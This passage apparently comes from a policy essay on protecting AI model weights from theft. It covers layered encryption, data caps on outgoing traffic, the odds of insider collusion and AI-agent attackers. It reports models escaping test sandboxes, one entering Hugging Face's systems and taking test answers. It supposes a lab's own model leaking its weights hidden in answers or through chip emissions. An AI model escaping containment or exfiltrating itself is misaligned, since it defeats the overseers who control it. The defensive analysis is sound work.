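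Labs can also make a single flaw less useful to a thief. The SL5 draft requires two encryption devices in series, from different makers, on every link between sites. A thief who could exploit a flaw in one device would still need a flaw in the other. This helps only if the two makers didn't use the same faulty component, as many companies did with Infineon's chips.

### A theft that leaves the original in place

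Guards may catch a burglar leaving with the jewels, but nobody can reliably get back a copy of the weights once it is on a computer abroad.

Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so the lab has to detect theft by measuring how much data leaves. A meter at the gateway records the volume even if the thief has encrypted the data. RAND also suggests placing a fake copy of the weights where no employee should open it, though many of its experts doubted that such traps work.

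An attack therefore has to count as successful once a useful part of the weights has been stolen, even if the rest has not. RAND thinks a quarter could be dangerous and doubts that 1% would be useful. The sample's threshold of 100 gigabytes is 10% of the full file but 40% of a 4-bit copy. A cautious lab might choose 25 gigabytes, which would cut the 93 days to 23. That is too short for a 30-day response, so the lab would need a tighter cap or faster detection.

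### People who are allowed in

An employee with the right access doesn't need to cut a cage or break into a server. The experts in RAND's survey gave criminal groups a 60% to 80% chance of bribing or otherwise persuading an insider at an ordinary technology company to help them. They put the chance above 80% for top state operations.

A test can measure how many people would have to help a spy copy the weights. RAND already wants testers to have employees' credentials, and the SL5 draft requires two authorized people for critical operations on the weights. Suppose 20 people can approve a copy, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to help a spy. The chance that the spy can find enough help is about 2% if one person can approve the copy alone, and about 0.02% if two have to agree.

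The real benefit is smaller because the people involved aren't independent. A spy can use the first recruit to find the second, or threaten both. But a lab can check whether two named custodians would have to cooperate, and that condition belongs in the requirement alongside the time rating in minutes.

The data cap also slows insiders, provided they can't raise it or send out a drive on their own authority. The testers should try to persuade staff to do both.

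### What an hour buys an AI agent

Measuring security in man-hours assumes that skilled people are scarce. A thief with enough computing power can run a thousand AI agents at once, which may do a thousand hours of work in one hour. Next year's agents may also do more work per hour. GSA's 20 man-hours would then be a poor guide to how long a software defence could last.

AI agents have already broken into real systems. Channel Insider's *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents* describes cases from mid-2026 in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI got out of their test environments during security evaluations. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased OpenAI model entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took test answers from its database.

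Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the attack with the help of an open AI model, before OpenAI contacted them. AI can therefore shorten the response as well as the attack. The account gives no times for either, so it doesn't show which one AI shortened more.

A test of software defences should specify the AI model, the number of agents and the computing budget, and should be repeated when a much stronger model appears. Results in "agent-hours" would not be comparable from one year to the next. Even money is an unstable measure, since the same budget buys more capable agents each year.

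AI agents make less difference to the two barriers in the sample. They can help burglars plan, but they don't make a grinder cut faster, and ten thousand agents inside an enclave still share the same 100 kilobits per second of bandwidth. This is the best reason to base a timed requirement mainly on physical limits and use software tests to look for ways around them.

The attacker may also be the lab's own model. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous agents as insiders, and Thiergart and colleagues include models that try to copy themselves out, though their draft has no measures specifically against this. A model could hide pieces of its weights in ordinary answers. A content filter might miss them, but the cap would still slow the leak. The model might even signal through a chip's electromagnetic emissions, which is one reason for the shielded racks.

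Agents could still weaken the cap without sending data any faster, by finding a way to make a useful copy smaller. Halving its size would halve the copying time without changing the gateway's test results.
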